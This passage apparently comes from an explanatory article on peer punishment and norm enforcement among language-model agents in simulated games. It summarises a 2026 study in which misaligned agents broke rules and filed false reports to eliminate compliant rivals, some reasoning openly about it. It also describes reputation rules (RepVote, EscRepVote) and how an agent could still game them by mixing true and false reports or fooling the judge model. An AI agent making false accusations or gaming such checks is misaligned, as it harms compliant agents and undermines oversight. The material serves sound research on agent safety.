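| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment lowered contributions slightly at every model size. Three of the mid-sized models punished generous players more than those who gave less, and only the largest model clearly targeted players who gave little. Punishing generous players may explain part of the decline, but not all of it, since contributions fell just as much with the 3-billion-parameter model, which showed no such bias.

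People who punish contributors are often retaliating for punishment they have received, but these models were not. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next, and two of the three models already punished generous players in the first round. The third, the 7-billion-parameter model, did the opposite in that round. Teo treats the targeting result as tentative because it changed with the wording of the instructions. The software also recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

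### False reports

Punishing in these games is expensive for the punisher, which discourages justified and unjustified punishment alike. On a real platform, reporting another agent may cost nothing. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens then in three simulated environments:

- In a marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents advertise products on social media and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users.
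- In a chatbot environment, the same numbers of agents answer users' requests in pairs, and the agent whose answer more users prefer earns a point.
- In a fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents share a lake, and if they take too many fish, the stock collapses and nobody earns anything more.

Each environment had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code, material unrelated to the marketing, chatbot and fishing environments. Others had instructions to win at all costs, and some versions of these instructions also hinted at misusing the reporting system or explicitly ordered it. Any agent could report any other, and under the first rule tested, a single report removed the reported agent for the rest of the 15 rounds.

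The bad agents broke the rules more often and also reported innocent competitors. Those with the extra training made these false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, although nobody had trained or told them to, and some wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a rival. In these two environments, agents that followed the rules disappeared nearly as fast as those that broke them. The main experiments used one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced the same pattern.

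In the fishing environment, the specially trained bad agents mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because removing any competitor helps a marketing agent, whereas a fishing agent benefits most from removing those who overfish. Bad agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the fishing agents were gone within three rounds.

### Making false reports less useful

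To guard against false reports, the rule called Checked has a small language model read the accused agent's last three rounds. The model removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. The reporter isn't penalized for a false report, though, so it can try again in the next round. The Backfire rule adds a penalty by removing the reporter when the model finds no clear violation, but this punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie.

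Ye and Steinhardt's other two rules keep a record of each agent's reliability. In RepVote, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has a reputation of

ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the small model checks the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a history of false reports can no longer trigger one by itself.

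An agent can get around this by mixing true and false reports. Two valid reports for each false one keep its reputation at 2/3, so a third of its reports can be false. EscRepVote closes this gap by making each false report count for more than the last:

ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + 3·(1 + 2 + … + f)).

Three false reports and no valid ones reduce an agent's reputation to 0.33 under RepVote and 0.10 under EscRepVote. To keep a reputation of 2/3 under EscRepVote, an agent needs 6 valid reports to make up for one false report and 90 for five. If it makes 1,000 reports, at most 17 can be false, compared with 333 under RepVote.

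Ye and Steinhardt compared how quickly each rule removed violators with how quickly it removed compliant agents. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The table gives results for the bad agents with extra training ("trained") and those explicitly ordered to abuse the system ("ordered").

| Rule | Marketing, trained | Chatbot, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, ordered | Chatbot, ordered | Fishing, ordered |
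|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire does best against agents that constantly file false reports, because it removes agents for false reports. But in the chatbot environment with trained bad agents, it did worse than random removal. EscRepVote was first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, which makes it the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents to expect. When matched on the rate of removing violators, Ye and Steinhardt's best rule wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as a rule that removes an agent after any report. It also usually needed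 fewer checks than Checked.

Under EscRepVote, a compliant agent loses its place only if the small model wrongly finds a violation. Reputation reduces the number of false reports that lead to a check, so the model has fewer chances to make that mistake. An agent that learned to fool the model could defeat the system, and Ye and Steinhardt didn't test this. Suspicion scores add up, so several agents with poor reputations could still force a check together. The results also depend on another language model's judgment of who broke the rules, which agreed with a more expensive judge in 81% to 89% of cases.

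### Comparison with a shared penalty

A shared penalty avoids false accusations because no agent has to accuse another. An agent can trigger the penalty only by causing a harm, and it then loses as much as its partners do. Every innocent member is penalised too. Individual punishment can spare them, but only if the punishers can tell who did what. The berry planters' colours showed their recent behaviour, and the prisoner's dilemma players could see each other's moves. In a team where each agent sees only its own part of the work, agents often can't tell which of their peers caused a harm.

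False accusations also weaken the incentive to behave well. In the four-agent example, suppose peers can impose a fine of 6 and there is no shared penalty. Taking care lowers an agent's payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the agent's chance of a fine by more than one in six. If peers fine careless agents in 50% of rounds and careful ones in 10%, care reduces an agent's expected fines by 2.4 per round. If false reports raise the second figure to 40%, the reduction is only 0.6, and the agent does better to be careless. With a shared penalty of 6, care reduces an agent's expected penalty by 1.2 if its partners are careful, so peer punishment gives a stronger incentive only if it fines careless agents over 20 percentage points more often than careful ones. In the chatbot environment, removal on any report did little better than chance and fell far short of that gap.

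Group and individual punishment can also work together. The threat of a collapsed fishery resembles a shared penalty because it falls on everyone, regardless of who took the fish, and the specially trained bad agents reported honestly in that environment. A shared penalty might likewise give agents a reason to identify partners who are really careless. But avoiding the penalty would have to matter more to them than getting rid of a rival, and avoiding collapse evidently didn't for the fishing agents instructed to win at all costs.
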